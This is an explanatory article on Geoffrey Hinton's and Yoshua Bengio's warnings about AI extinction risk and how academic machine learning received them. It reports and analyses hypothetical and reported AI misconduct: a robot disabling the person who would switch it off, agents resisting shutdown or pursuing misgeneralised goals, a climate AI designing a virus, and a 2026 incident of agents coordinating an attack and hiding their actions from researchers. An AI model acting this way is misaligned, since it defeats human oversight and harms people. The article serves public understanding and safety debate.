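# Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's 2023 warnings of AI extinction risk and their effect on academic AI research

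## Who are Hinton and Bengio, and how did machine learning treat extinction risk before 2023?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who, with Yann LeCun, laid the foundations of deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI systems. In spring 2023, both began to say publicly that AI could escape human control and might even kill everyone. Their warnings drew wide attention because they came from people who had built the technology. Philosophers and a few computer scientists had been giving the same warning for years, and most AI researchers had dismissed it. Still, a handful of papers motivated by it had passed peer review at the field's leading conferences.

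Hinton began graduate work on AI at the University of Edinburgh in 1972. He bet on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. The idea was then in disrepute, according to Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation widely known. A network makes a prediction, and a loss function L measures how wrong it is. The algorithm then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each connection weight w contributed to the error. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that shrinks the error:

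w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is the size of the step. After enough steps a network with many layers (a "deep" one) can recognise images or predict text without anyone programming the rules. In 2012 Hinton's group in Toronto won the main image-recognition competition with AlexNet, a network of this kind, and within a few years most of the field had switched to the method.

Bengio finished his doctorate in 1991, did postdoctoral work at MIT and Bell Labs, and moved to the University of Montreal in 1993. There he built a group that he described to Bright, in *Deep Learning*, as the largest academic deep learning group in the world. Its work included early neural language models and, in 2014, an attention mechanism for translation that later language models also used. Hinton went to Google and LeCun to Facebook. Bengio remained a full-time professor, as Knight (2018) noted in *One of the fathers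 of AI is worried about its future*, though he also cofounded the company Element AI in 2016.

In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery gave all three the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. It cited them for making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing" (ACM, 2019). Silicon Republic's *‘Nobel prize of computing’ reveals three winning fathers of AI revolution* quotes the association as saying that their work first met with scepticism but had since become "the dominant paradigm in the field".

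### How researchers earn standing

Machine learning researchers publish their main results at conferences, while most sciences use journals. The three most important conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors submit papers with their names removed, several other researchers score each paper, and a more senior reviewer recommends a decision. Roughly a quarter of submissions are accepted, and these make up the main track. Each conference also hosts workshops, which last a day or two and have lighter review, so new or unusual topics tend to appear there first. Anyone can also post a preprint without peer review, and much influential work circulates that way long before a conference accepts it.

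Hiring committees and funders look at a candidate's main-track papers, citations, and past grants. A doctoral student who spends three years on a topic that main tracks won't accept finishes with few of these.

NeurIPS had also started asking authors about the possible harms of their work. It required a broader impact statement in 2020, as *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) recounts. In 2021 it made the statement optional and added ethics reviews that could lead to a paper's rejection.

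### The argument about control

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. In a public online exchange with LeCun, Bengio and others in 2019, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and coauthor of the standard AI textbook, gave perhaps the simplest example of why alignment might matter for survival. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

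A hypothetical robot earns one point for fetching coffee and nothing for anything else. There is a probability p that a person will switch it off on the way, but the robot has a button that disables the person. Pressing the button raises its expected score from 1 − p to 1, so the optimal robot presses it whenever p is above zero, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a wish to dominate.

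Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, a subgoal that helps a system reach many different final goals. Gaining money or computing power would be another. The fear is that a very capable agent (an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions) would have such reasons to resist people with almost any final goal. That could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it.

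LeCun thought this was relevant only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines gave them foolish objectives with no safeguards. In the example, he would add a penalty c for pressing the button. Pressing would then yield 1 − c, and the robot would press only if p were greater than c, so a large enough penalty would stop it. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who had just written an article with LeCun titled "Don't Fear the Terminator", added that the robot would also face retaliation from people. Russell replied that designers choose wrong objectives all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook once maximised clicks and later stopped, and Russell took this as proof of his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system.

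The disagreement was about whether people can write down every penalty that matters, or add the missing ones later, before a system can exploit the gaps, not about the arithmetic. LeCun expected this to be much easier with machines than with humans, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly. Russell worried that a capable machine would have a reason to prevent the edit.

These ideas mostly developed outside machine-learning conferences. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Steve Omohundro wrote about basic AI drives in 2008, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the general thesis about instrumental goals in a philosophy journal in 2012 and then in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer without an academic post, founded the Singularity Institute and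 later the discussion site LessWrong, where he and others blogged about the problem. Its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, was for more technical work. Russell, a mainstream computer scientist, also made the argument, above all in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Bostrom said that few academics worked on the subject because they did not want colleagues to confuse them with "crackpot type of things".

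### What main tracks had already accepted

Some of this material reached academic venues early, usually outside the main conference tracks. In 2015, an AI conference workshop included a paper by Yudkowsky and three coauthors on corrigibility, the problem of building an agent that lets people correct it or shut it down. By 2021 and 2022, NeurIPS and ICML were accepting papers on the same concerns in their main tracks.

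One of them turned the coffee argument into theorems. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, first circulated their work as a preprint and got it into NeurIPS in 2021. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A policy fixes which action the agent takes in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. They then defined the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, across many possible reward functions R:

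POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the total reward that an optimal policy collects starting from s, the discount rate γ sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the state it starts in. Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in gets the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3.

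The central proof uses a symmetry. If a reward function makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another state where the agent could settle makes that other state best. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart for every other state where the agent could settle, and when there are many such states, the counterparts outnumber it. With three alternatives to shutdown and rewards drawn independently, shutdown is best only one time in four. Turner and colleagues concluded that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid being switched off.

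The theorem holds, but only for optimal policies in finite, fully visible environments, and trained systems are rarely optimal. "Most" counts every rearrangement of rewards equally, whereas designers try to pick good ones. The step from avoiding shutdown to hoarding resources remained a conjecture. In May 2023 Alexander Turner, the lead author, added a note to the top of his forum post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. By then, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli at NeurIPS 2022, had extended the result beyond optimal agents.

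The 2021 paper is carefully framed. Its abstract reports that some researchers "speculate" about power-seeking, that others see no need for human-like instincts in machines, and that a formal theory can clarify the discussion. The introduction cites LeCun and Zador for the sceptical side and takes no position on when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. A reviewer could accept the theorems while thinking Bostrom wrong. But the discussion section warns that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. The 2022 follow-up was blunter, and its abstract opens with the "enormous risks" that power-seeking systems would pose.

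*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), published at ICML in 2022, reported experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The researchers trained the agents on a simple video game where the agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles, ran to the right-hand end and mostly ignored the coin. It had kept its abilities but pursued the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

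In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and it trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. When tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. The agent had learned to pursue an instrumental goal, collecting keys, for its own sake.

The ideas for the keys game and one of the maze experiments came from a post on the AI Alignment Forum, and most of the authors had met at AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme. For the ICML audience, they presented the phenomenon as a kind of "out-of-distribution generalization failure", meaning poor performance on data unlike the training data, which machine-learning researchers had studied for years. They wrote that they chose their term partly to stress this connection and to avoid relying on the forum's contested notion of a model that runs its own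 internal optimisation. But in the introduction they cite Bostrom and write that highly advanced systems with wrong goals could lead to "human disempowerment".

Authors could evidently state the fear in a main-track paper when its contribution was a proof or an experiment that reviewers could check. The accepted papers can't show how many similar ones reviewers rejected, or why. Such papers were also a small part of safety research. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers found in searches up to November 2023. Of eight types of risk, noisy data and outliers came up most often, and undesirable behaviour, which includes corrigibility, came up least. The review left out the forums, where much of the alignment discussion took place.

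Most of the money for the two lines of work came from donors who already cared about the subject. Turner had support from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Long-Term Future Fund, and Langosco and colleagues had support from AI Safety Camp and Open Philanthropy. Public agencies supported only individual authors. The US National Science Foundation funded one of Turner's coauthors, and the German Research Foundation funded one of Langosco's.

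### What senior researchers said

In 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main professional association for AI, gathered researchers at Asilomar in California to discuss long-term dangers. Bart Selman of Cornell, who helped organise the panel, told The New Yorker that the general mood was that the subject was interesting but "it's not going to happen". The tone had shifted somewhat by 2015, when many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and academics applied for a share of the ten million dollars that Elon Musk had pledged for safety research. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, still thought it ridiculous to discuss such dangers when AI was "eons away".

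At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, Hinton told Bostrom that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and that he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Asked whether anyone could control such a machine, he said there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". He said he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Hinton already accepted much of the argument that people could lose control of AI, but he thought the danger was decades away.

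Bengio was more dismissive at first. David Krueger, who was already worried about extinction when he joined Bengio's lab as a master's student in 2013, recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that Bengio blamed the alarm over Bostrom's book on people who "read too much science fiction". Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play the concerns down. An email argument in the lab ran to 66 replies, 11 of them Bengio's, and Krueger also remembers him pointing out that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. Krueger is a committed campaigner writing a decade later, so the quotations may not be exact, but an article from the time is consistent with his account. MIT Technology Review's January 2016 interview with Bengio, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, ran under a line saying that people who feared dangerously intelligent machines were "misunderstanding the state of computer science". Editors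 usually write such lines, so the phrase may not be his.

He had probably begun to soften by then. A doctoral student from his lab, very likely Krueger again, reported in the LessWrong thread about that interview, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, that Bengio "has moved on this issue". A year later Bengio attended the conference on beneficial AI that produced the Asilomar Principles, but he told Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, that his highlight was the economists' session.

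In his fullest early statement, from the 2019 exchange with Russell and LeCun, Bengio was not alarmed about the risk, but he did not dismiss it as "too much science fiction" either. He wrote that it was "not clear we can for sure" handle misaligned values, but that it was reasonable to expect people would manage it in future. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell, given the stakes, was not. He thought machines that could foil human attempts to set their objectives were probably not near, but he found it hard to rule them out and wanted more research. He seemed more troubled by the chance that one greedy or foolish person would release a dangerous system.

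In the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all playing down the risk in the years after 2012. Hinton's 2015 remarks suggest his view was more mixed. Krueger also recalls deep learning researchers dismissing Russell as a "good old-fashioned AI" researcher, after the approach they had displaced, and Andrew Ng, another leading figure in the field, comparing the worry to overpopulation on Mars. From about 2016, open mockery gave way to polite indifference. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and return to their own topic.

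It is harder to establish whether the subject damaged careers. Krueger told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that extinction had been "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field and that researchers "feared for their careers" if they raised it. He named nobody who had lost a post, a grant or a paper. His own career went well. He was at Cambridge when he joined Langosco's paper, and he later became a professor in Montreal. His testimony is good evidence that researchers faced ridicule and were afraid, but not that they were punished. Researchers who were put off by the fear would have chosen another topic, so nobody could identify them from conference proceedings.

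## Why did Hinton and Bengio change their minds in 2023?

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds mainly about how soon human-level AI might arrive. They had thought it was decades or more away, and the chatbots of late 2022 and early 2023 persuaded them that it might be close. Hinton also decided that digital computers have a better way of learning than brains do, and Bengio adopted that argument from him. Both already knew the argument that people would struggle to control machines smarter than themselves.

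### From ChatGPT to Hinton's resignation

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio recalls that he first looked for its failures and found some incoherent answers, but within a month or two was more and more impressed. In mid-March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Hinton, still at Google, told CBS that month that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take "20 years or less" (quoted in Prakash, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google and says he regrets his life’s work*, 2023).

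Two weeks after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit backed by Elon Musk, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems*, a notice from Mila, the Montreal institute he founded. Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak signed too. LeCun publicly disagreed, as Bengio notes in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*.

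Hinton did not sign either, though he shared much of the worry. He told the New York Times that companies shouldn't scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it", and that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public before he quit. In early May he said that a halt might be rational, but that it was naive to expect one while companies and countries were competing. Brown reports those remarks in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* (2023) and puts the number of signatures by then at more than 27,000.

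When Bengio explained why he had signed the letter, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* (2023), he wrote more about political manipulation and power collecting in a few hands than about machines escaping control. He described an "unexpected acceleration" and said he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier. He allowed that someone might develop dangerous autonomous systems, but he thought it technically wrong to suggest that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. He didn't publish a detailed argument about loss of control until *How Rogue AIs may Arise* in May.

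On 1 May the New York Times reported that Hinton, then 75, had left Google after working there part-time for a decade. Hinton thought the article implied that he had left to criticise the company. He replied on Twitter the same day that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had acted "very responsibly", as CNN reported. Two days later he gave his age as part of the reason for leaving. In a June 2024 oral history interview, Galanos and Hinton (2024), he said more bluntly that he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn people. These explanations are compatible, since a man near retirement can choose to leave when it frees him to talk, and none of them supports the popular story that he resigned in protest at Google.

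### Why Hinton thinks computers learn better than brains

Hinton already doubted in 2015 that less intelligent things could control more intelligent ones. As late as 2021, he told graduating students in Mumbai that robots taking over was "a very long way off" and that autonomous weapons frightened him more. In 2023 he gave up a different belief, that brains were better. He told Lazarus of The Spectator that he had held it for 49 of the 50 years he worked on neural networks.

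His argument starts with many identical copies of one network, each on its own machine. Every copy gets a different portion of the data and uses backpropagation to work out how its connection weights should change. The machines then average those changes and apply the result to every copy:

w ← w − η · (1/N) · Σᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂w

Here N is the number of copies and Lᵢ is copy i's error on its own data. If the portions are equal, the average is exactly the change that a single network would have computed from all the data. Each copy has now also learned from the data that the other copies saw. The copies are still identical, so they can repeat the process. Companies already train large models this way.

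The averaging works because a given connection does the same job in every copy, which requires hardware precise enough to run exactly the same computation anywhere. Each brain is wired differently, and its connection strengths suit the particular neurons they join, so one person's strengths would be useless in another person's head. A pupil instead has to observe what a teacher says and does, and adjust their own connections until they can produce something similar. Hinton called education "a slow and painful process" in the abstract of a Cambridge lecture on 25 May 2023, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). He granted that hardware like the brain's needs far less power. But what it has learned dies with it, whereas a digital model can run again on any suitable machine.

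Bengio later quantified the difference, noting that speech carries about 39 bits per second. At that rate, reciting a trillion weights of 16 bits each would take about 13,000 years. This comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because a short sentence can teach a lot to a listener who already knows the background, but no plausible correction would eliminate so large a gap.

Hinton sometimes overstated how freely the copies share what they learn. He told his audience in early May that whenever one model learns something, all the others know it. That is true in training, but the chatbots of 2023 didn't change their weights while talking to users, so deployed copies learned nothing from each other until the company trained the model again. If copies train separately for a long time, their weights can also become so different that averaging them ruins what the copies learned.

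Hinton's second piece of evidence was the number of connections. A human brain has about 100 trillion, and he put the network behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion. Yet he said GPT-4 had "hundreds of times more" knowledge than any one person, so perhaps it had a "much better learning algorithm". Hamilton (2023) reports these figures in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter than humans*. At the conference that week Hinton said a thousand times as much, and the figure was thousands in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. If a model holds a thousand times the knowledge in a hundredth of the connections, it holds 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection.

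The connection counts are not the argument's weak point. OpenAI never published GPT-4's size, but *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, a LessWrong post, gives 1.8 trillion connections as the best public estimate. The brain would still have about 56 times as many. The post also points out that a brain connection is probably more complex than an artificial one, which makes it more surprising that the model stores so much information.

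Nobody had measured how much more GPT-4 knew than a person, whether hundreds or thousands of times. Many of a brain's connections handle sight and movement, which contribute little to recalling facts from text. Models of GPT-4's generation also trained on trillions of words, thousands of times what a person could read in a lifetime, so GPT-4 could know more than a person even if its way of learning was worse.

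Brains and language models face nearly opposite problems. An 80-year-old has lived about 2.5 billion seconds, so the brain has some 40,000 connections for every second of experience. A language model has at least a word or so of training text for each connection. A method that packs a lot of data into few connections might be poor at learning a lot from little data. Hinton replied that a trained model learns new things quickly, much as a physicist absorbs a new finding faster than a school student does. That's a fair point about trained models, but their training takes trillions of words, far more than a physicist needs.

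The count is therefore weak evidence for a better algorithm. The argument about copying is much stronger and doesn't depend on the count, because copying lets a machine get through more data than any brain can. This is a good reason to expect that machines that reach human level will go beyond it, but it doesn't show when they will reach it or whether they will turn on people. Hinton based his view of the timing on how good the language models had become, and his view of the danger on the argument about instrumental goals that Russell had made with the coffee robot.

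TIME's 2023 forecast that AI systems might have 100 trillion connections in less than five years has held up poorly. According to the LessWrong post, it was unclear two and a half years after GPT-4's release whether any company had deployed a larger model.

### Bengio's account of his own change

Bengio read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He wrote in the August 2023 essay that he had understood the argument intellectually but went on feeling good about his work. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and that nobody could design safety measures for it without knowing what it would look like. He was "somehow looking the other way" on misuse and catastrophe.

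ChatGPT's command of language surprised Bengio. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little beyond using more computing power and more or better data. This alarmed him more because he had spent over two years developing a way to train large networks that might supply the deliberate reasoning they still lacked. If that or something like it worked, AI could quickly close the remaining gap with humans. Hinton's point about copying, which Bengio credits to the Cambridge lecture, led him to conclude that human-level systems would automatically become superhuman. He also read more of the safety research and decided that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. His acknowledgements include David Krueger, the former student who had argued with him about extinction years before.

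So the two men's changes of mind are not independent evidence. Both were reacting to the same few products, and Bengio took part of his reasoning from Hinton. A shorter timeline was also not enough by itself to cause alarm. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a US Senate subcommittee in July that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive, yet LeCun remained unworried.

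Bengio's dates were rough judgements, and their wording shifted over a single summer. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), published in June, he said his horizon had shrunk from 20–100 years to 5–20 years, and gave the new range as a 95% confidence interval for superhuman AI. The August essay gives the same 5–20 years for human-level AI, at 90% confidence. In a June interview with Mannie (2023) of Global News, he gave a range of a few years to a few decades.

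Bengio's explanation of why he hadn't worried earlier became harsher over time. In 2023 he wrote that it is painful for researchers to think their work might be destructive, and that people take comfort in reassuring arguments. In his October 2026 open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he says he fell into "the trap of motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe in order to continue the work he loved, and minimised the arguments of colleagues who warned him. He writes that when ChatGPT came out, the dissonance became too much and he felt he had no choice.

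The records from 2023 show a slower change. Bengio first looked for ChatGPT's faults, and his concern "gradually grew" through the winter and spring. TIME, which interviewed him that August, described a "visceral" first reaction but also reported that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. Five months after ChatGPT's release, he was still writing mostly about misuse by people. The 2026 letter compresses these months into a sudden realisation followed by action, which makes a better example for the AI company staff Bengio was trying to persuade to resign. The 2023 texts are more reliable for the dates.

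Bengio's confession of motivated reasoning is harder to check. It fits Krueger's memories of the lab, and it doesn't flatter him. But in the 2019 exchange with Russell and LeCun, he had conceded more than someone in denial usually would. The systems of 2019 were also weak enough that an unbiased person could have expected a long wait. Bengio wrote in 2023 that biases probably still affected his thinking, and by 2026 he had a new possible source of bias. He had founded LawZero, a nonprofit that raises money to build safer AI, and alarm about existing systems strengthens its case for funding.

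### Odds and remedies since 2023

Hinton soon shortened his timeline again, to five to 20 years, in an interview that Technology Times republished, though he wouldn't rule out one or two years, or a hundred. Later in 2023 he told an audience at the University of Toronto that his best guess was that AI would take over, and that he hoped he was wrong, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk on responsible AI*. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years was 10% to 20%. The two statements are compatible because machines could take control without killing everyone. Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, reports that in September 2026 Hinton called the risk of losing control significant and said experts were guessing at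 the odds.

Bengio offered a formula in the June 2023 FAQ and left readers to supply the numbers:

risk ≈ P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D)

P_A is the chance that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. Given that, P_B is the chance that someone deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, and P_C is the chance that someone makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. The square bracket is the chance of at least one of these, treating them as independent. P_D is the chance that existing defences protect people anyway. If the first three probabilities are each 50% and P_D is 90%, the risk is about 4%. If P_D is only 50%, the risk is about 19%.

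By 2026 Bengio had little faith in the defences. That September he told a meeting at UN headquarters that if capabilities keep advancing and nobody solves alignment, it is "almost certain" that some AIs will be smart enough to get through (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). Under those conditions, P_D in the formula moves towards zero, though he gave no date. He wrote in the October letter that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable, which makes the exact percentage matter less.

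Real incidents changed the debate in 2026. In February, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year". In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents carried out a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Hinton cited how the agents had worked together and hidden their actions from researchers.

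On 16 September Hinton briefed US senators of both parties in private. Senator Bernie Sanders convened the session, and the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra were also on the programme, according to Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. The same week, just after one senator's objection had blocked a bill to create shutdown powers, he said that a "kill switch" for AI wouldn't hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). He had given a reason in 2023, when he said that a machine that can't pull levers itself can persuade people to pull them.

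In 2023 Hinton said he had no simple solution to push, but he suggested a treaty on weaponised AI modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. He now wants independent evaluators to test models for the government, which he compares to the US Food and Drug Administration's checks on medicines. He says regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. He also supports slowing down, but thinks the slowdown that leading companies have endorsed is not enough.

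Hinton has also become more interested in what AI systems care about. In one of his examples, people ask an AI to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that they wanted a better world to live in. More intelligence would help here if the system's main concern were human well-being, but Hinton thinks that at present its main concern is whatever goal it has been given. He adds that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people to get things done.

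Bengio addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, a year after his first briefing there. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), he named misuse, concentrated power and loss of control as global threats. He called for licences for the most advanced AI, compulsory liability insurance and reporting of all security incidents. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave similar warnings at the same session, but that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected new global controls.

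Bengio's proposals go further than Hinton's. He wants developers to satisfy independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy, which would let a regulator block a model before it is trained. In the October letter he doubted that governments would regulate in time, but said he had never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control. He is pursuing this technical alternative at LawZero. Hinton praised Google's conduct when he left, whereas Bengio now asks researchers at the leading companies to leave if they truly prioritise safety, though he grants that those who stay have far more information and resources than outsiders.

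## What is Bengio's argument that AI could go rogue, and does it hold?

In May 2023 Bengio set out his case in a blog essay, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, structured like a short mathematical paper with definitions, hypotheses and claims. It concludes only that once people know how to make superintelligent AI, meaning AI smarter than humans across the board, someone could build one capable of causing a catastrophe. The conclusion holds if the premises do, but it leaves open how likely anyone is to build such a system and whether the system would get past everyone trying to stop it. Most of the serious objections are about those two questions.

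### The argument step by step

In slightly shortened form, the argument runs:

- Definition 1: An AI is potentially rogue if it acts autonomously and could do catastrophic harm to a large share of humanity.
- Definition 2: An autonomous goal-directed entity sets its own goals, tries to achieve them and can act accordingly. These may be subgoals of goals that people gave it.
- Hypothesis 1: Human-level intelligence is possible because brains are biological machines.
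- Hypothesis 2: A computer that could learn as well as a human would generally surpass human intelligence, because computers have extra technological advantages.
- Claim 1: If both hypotheses are true, someone could build an autonomous, goal-directed, superintelligent AI.
- Claim 2: Such an AI would be potentially rogue if its goals did not strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
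- Claim 3: If both hypotheses are true, someone could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as people know the principles behind superintelligence.

Claim 1 depends on both hypotheses and on the fact that reinforcement learning already produces systems that pursue goals. Claim 2 needs neither hypothesis and follows more or less from the definitions. Claim 3 combines claims 1 and 2 and adds that alignment can fail. To support this addition, Bengio points to over two decades of safety research that have shown how hard alignment is.

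Few scientists would reject hypothesis 1. Bengio thinks anyone who does must either believe in something supernatural in the brain or deny that intelligence comes down to computations that other hardware could run. Hypothesis 2 rests mainly on the copying argument he shares with Hinton. But that argument applies only to a computer that can already learn as well as a person, and Bengio grants that evolution gave brains some learning tricks that current systems lack.

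The conclusion is weaker than it looks. Because definition 1 already contains a "could", claim 3 means only that someone could build an AI that could do catastrophic harm. Under claim 2, an agent also counts as potentially rogue whenever its goals don't guarantee good behaviour, even if it always behaves well. Bengio acknowledges that harm may follow but need not, and that the possibility of building a rogue AI doesn't mean anyone will.

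Bengio is less open about an assumption in claim 2. He infers that an AI smarter than every human could cause a catastrophe, without asking who would resist it. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lays out the usual version of the argument, which includes a separate step claiming that badly motivated AIs, on the scale likely to occur, could take control of the future from humans. Bengio's argument also needs that step to support a fear of extinction.

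### What Bengio borrowed and what he added

Writers on LessWrong and at independent institutes had discussed the difficulty of alignment, instrumental goals and wireheading (a system seizing its own reward signal) for years before Bengio took them up. A blog post doesn't need full references, but the eight in Bengio's essay would give a machine-learning researcher little idea of how much of it began on such forums. He cites Russell's *Human Compatible* for alignment, a 2014 journal article by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for wireheading, and a 2023 preprint by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks for evolutionary pressure on AIs. He cites Bostrom only for a paper that considers global surveillance as a way to prevent catastrophe, an idea Bengio rejects. He does not cite Yudkowsky or Omohundro, and he credits examples of instrumental goals to "the AI safety literature" in general.

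Much of what he added was for that reader. He backed hypothesis 2 with engineering papers on training one network across many machines. He explained misalignment by using corporations as an example. Society wants them to provide useful goods and services but instructs them to maximise profit within the law. Corporations get better at finding loopholes as they become more powerful, and they can also lobby to change the law.

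When a member of LessWrong reposted Bengio's essay there, one commenter praised it for avoiding jargon and in-group references, and for making a point that forum writers rarely discussed, that even if people learned to build safe superintelligent AI, others might still build a rogue one. Another reader thought the essay should have covered "inner misalignment", failures such as the game-playing agent that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. A third replied that this was just one more way of not knowing how to align AI. The reply is logically fair, but the omission makes the essay read as if the main difficulty were wording the goal properly.

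### Four routes to a rogue AI

Bengio thinks the fastest route to a rogue AI is for someone to build one on purpose. Hatred and psychosis have always led a few people to violence, but such people rarely have the means to harm all of humanity. That would change if the method for building such an AI were public and the hardware were cheap. Building a nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise, while someone could give an AI a murderous goal in plain English. Within months of ChatGPT's release, users had found "jailbreaks", prompts that bypassed its restrictions. In the June 2023 FAQ, Bengio mentions Chaos-GPT, a jokey demonstration that someone could instruct an AI to destroy humanity, though the AI of the time was too weak to do it.

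This route doesn't require the AI to disobey anyone. *ASI existential risk* similarly argues that many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find it implausible that a superintelligence would turn on humans, even though the world may also be vulnerable to dangerous technologies that AI helps to create.

Instrumental goals can lead to disaster even when nobody intends harm. Bengio's best-known example is an AI told to fix climate change. Because human activity causes the warming, having fewer people alive would help achieve the goal, so the AI designs a virus that decimates the population. The people who gave the order had not defined harm clearly enough.

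In July 2024 Bengio put the problem in a more general form, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. People give an AI a main goal G and a safety specification S, probably in ordinary language. The AI then looks for the plan x that does best on the goal among those that the specification permits:

x\* = argmax G(x), over all x that satisfy S

The search tends to end in a loophole unless there is an easy way to achieve G that is acceptable under every reading of S. Suppose replacing power stations gets 60% of the way to the climate target and the virus gets 95%. A system that compares only these numbers picks the virus unless S excludes it. Adding "do not kill anyone" to S excludes the virus, but the next-best plan might be to make most people infertile. Legislators patch laws in the same way when companies find loopholes, but Bengio doubts people would get many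 chances to do this with a superintelligence.

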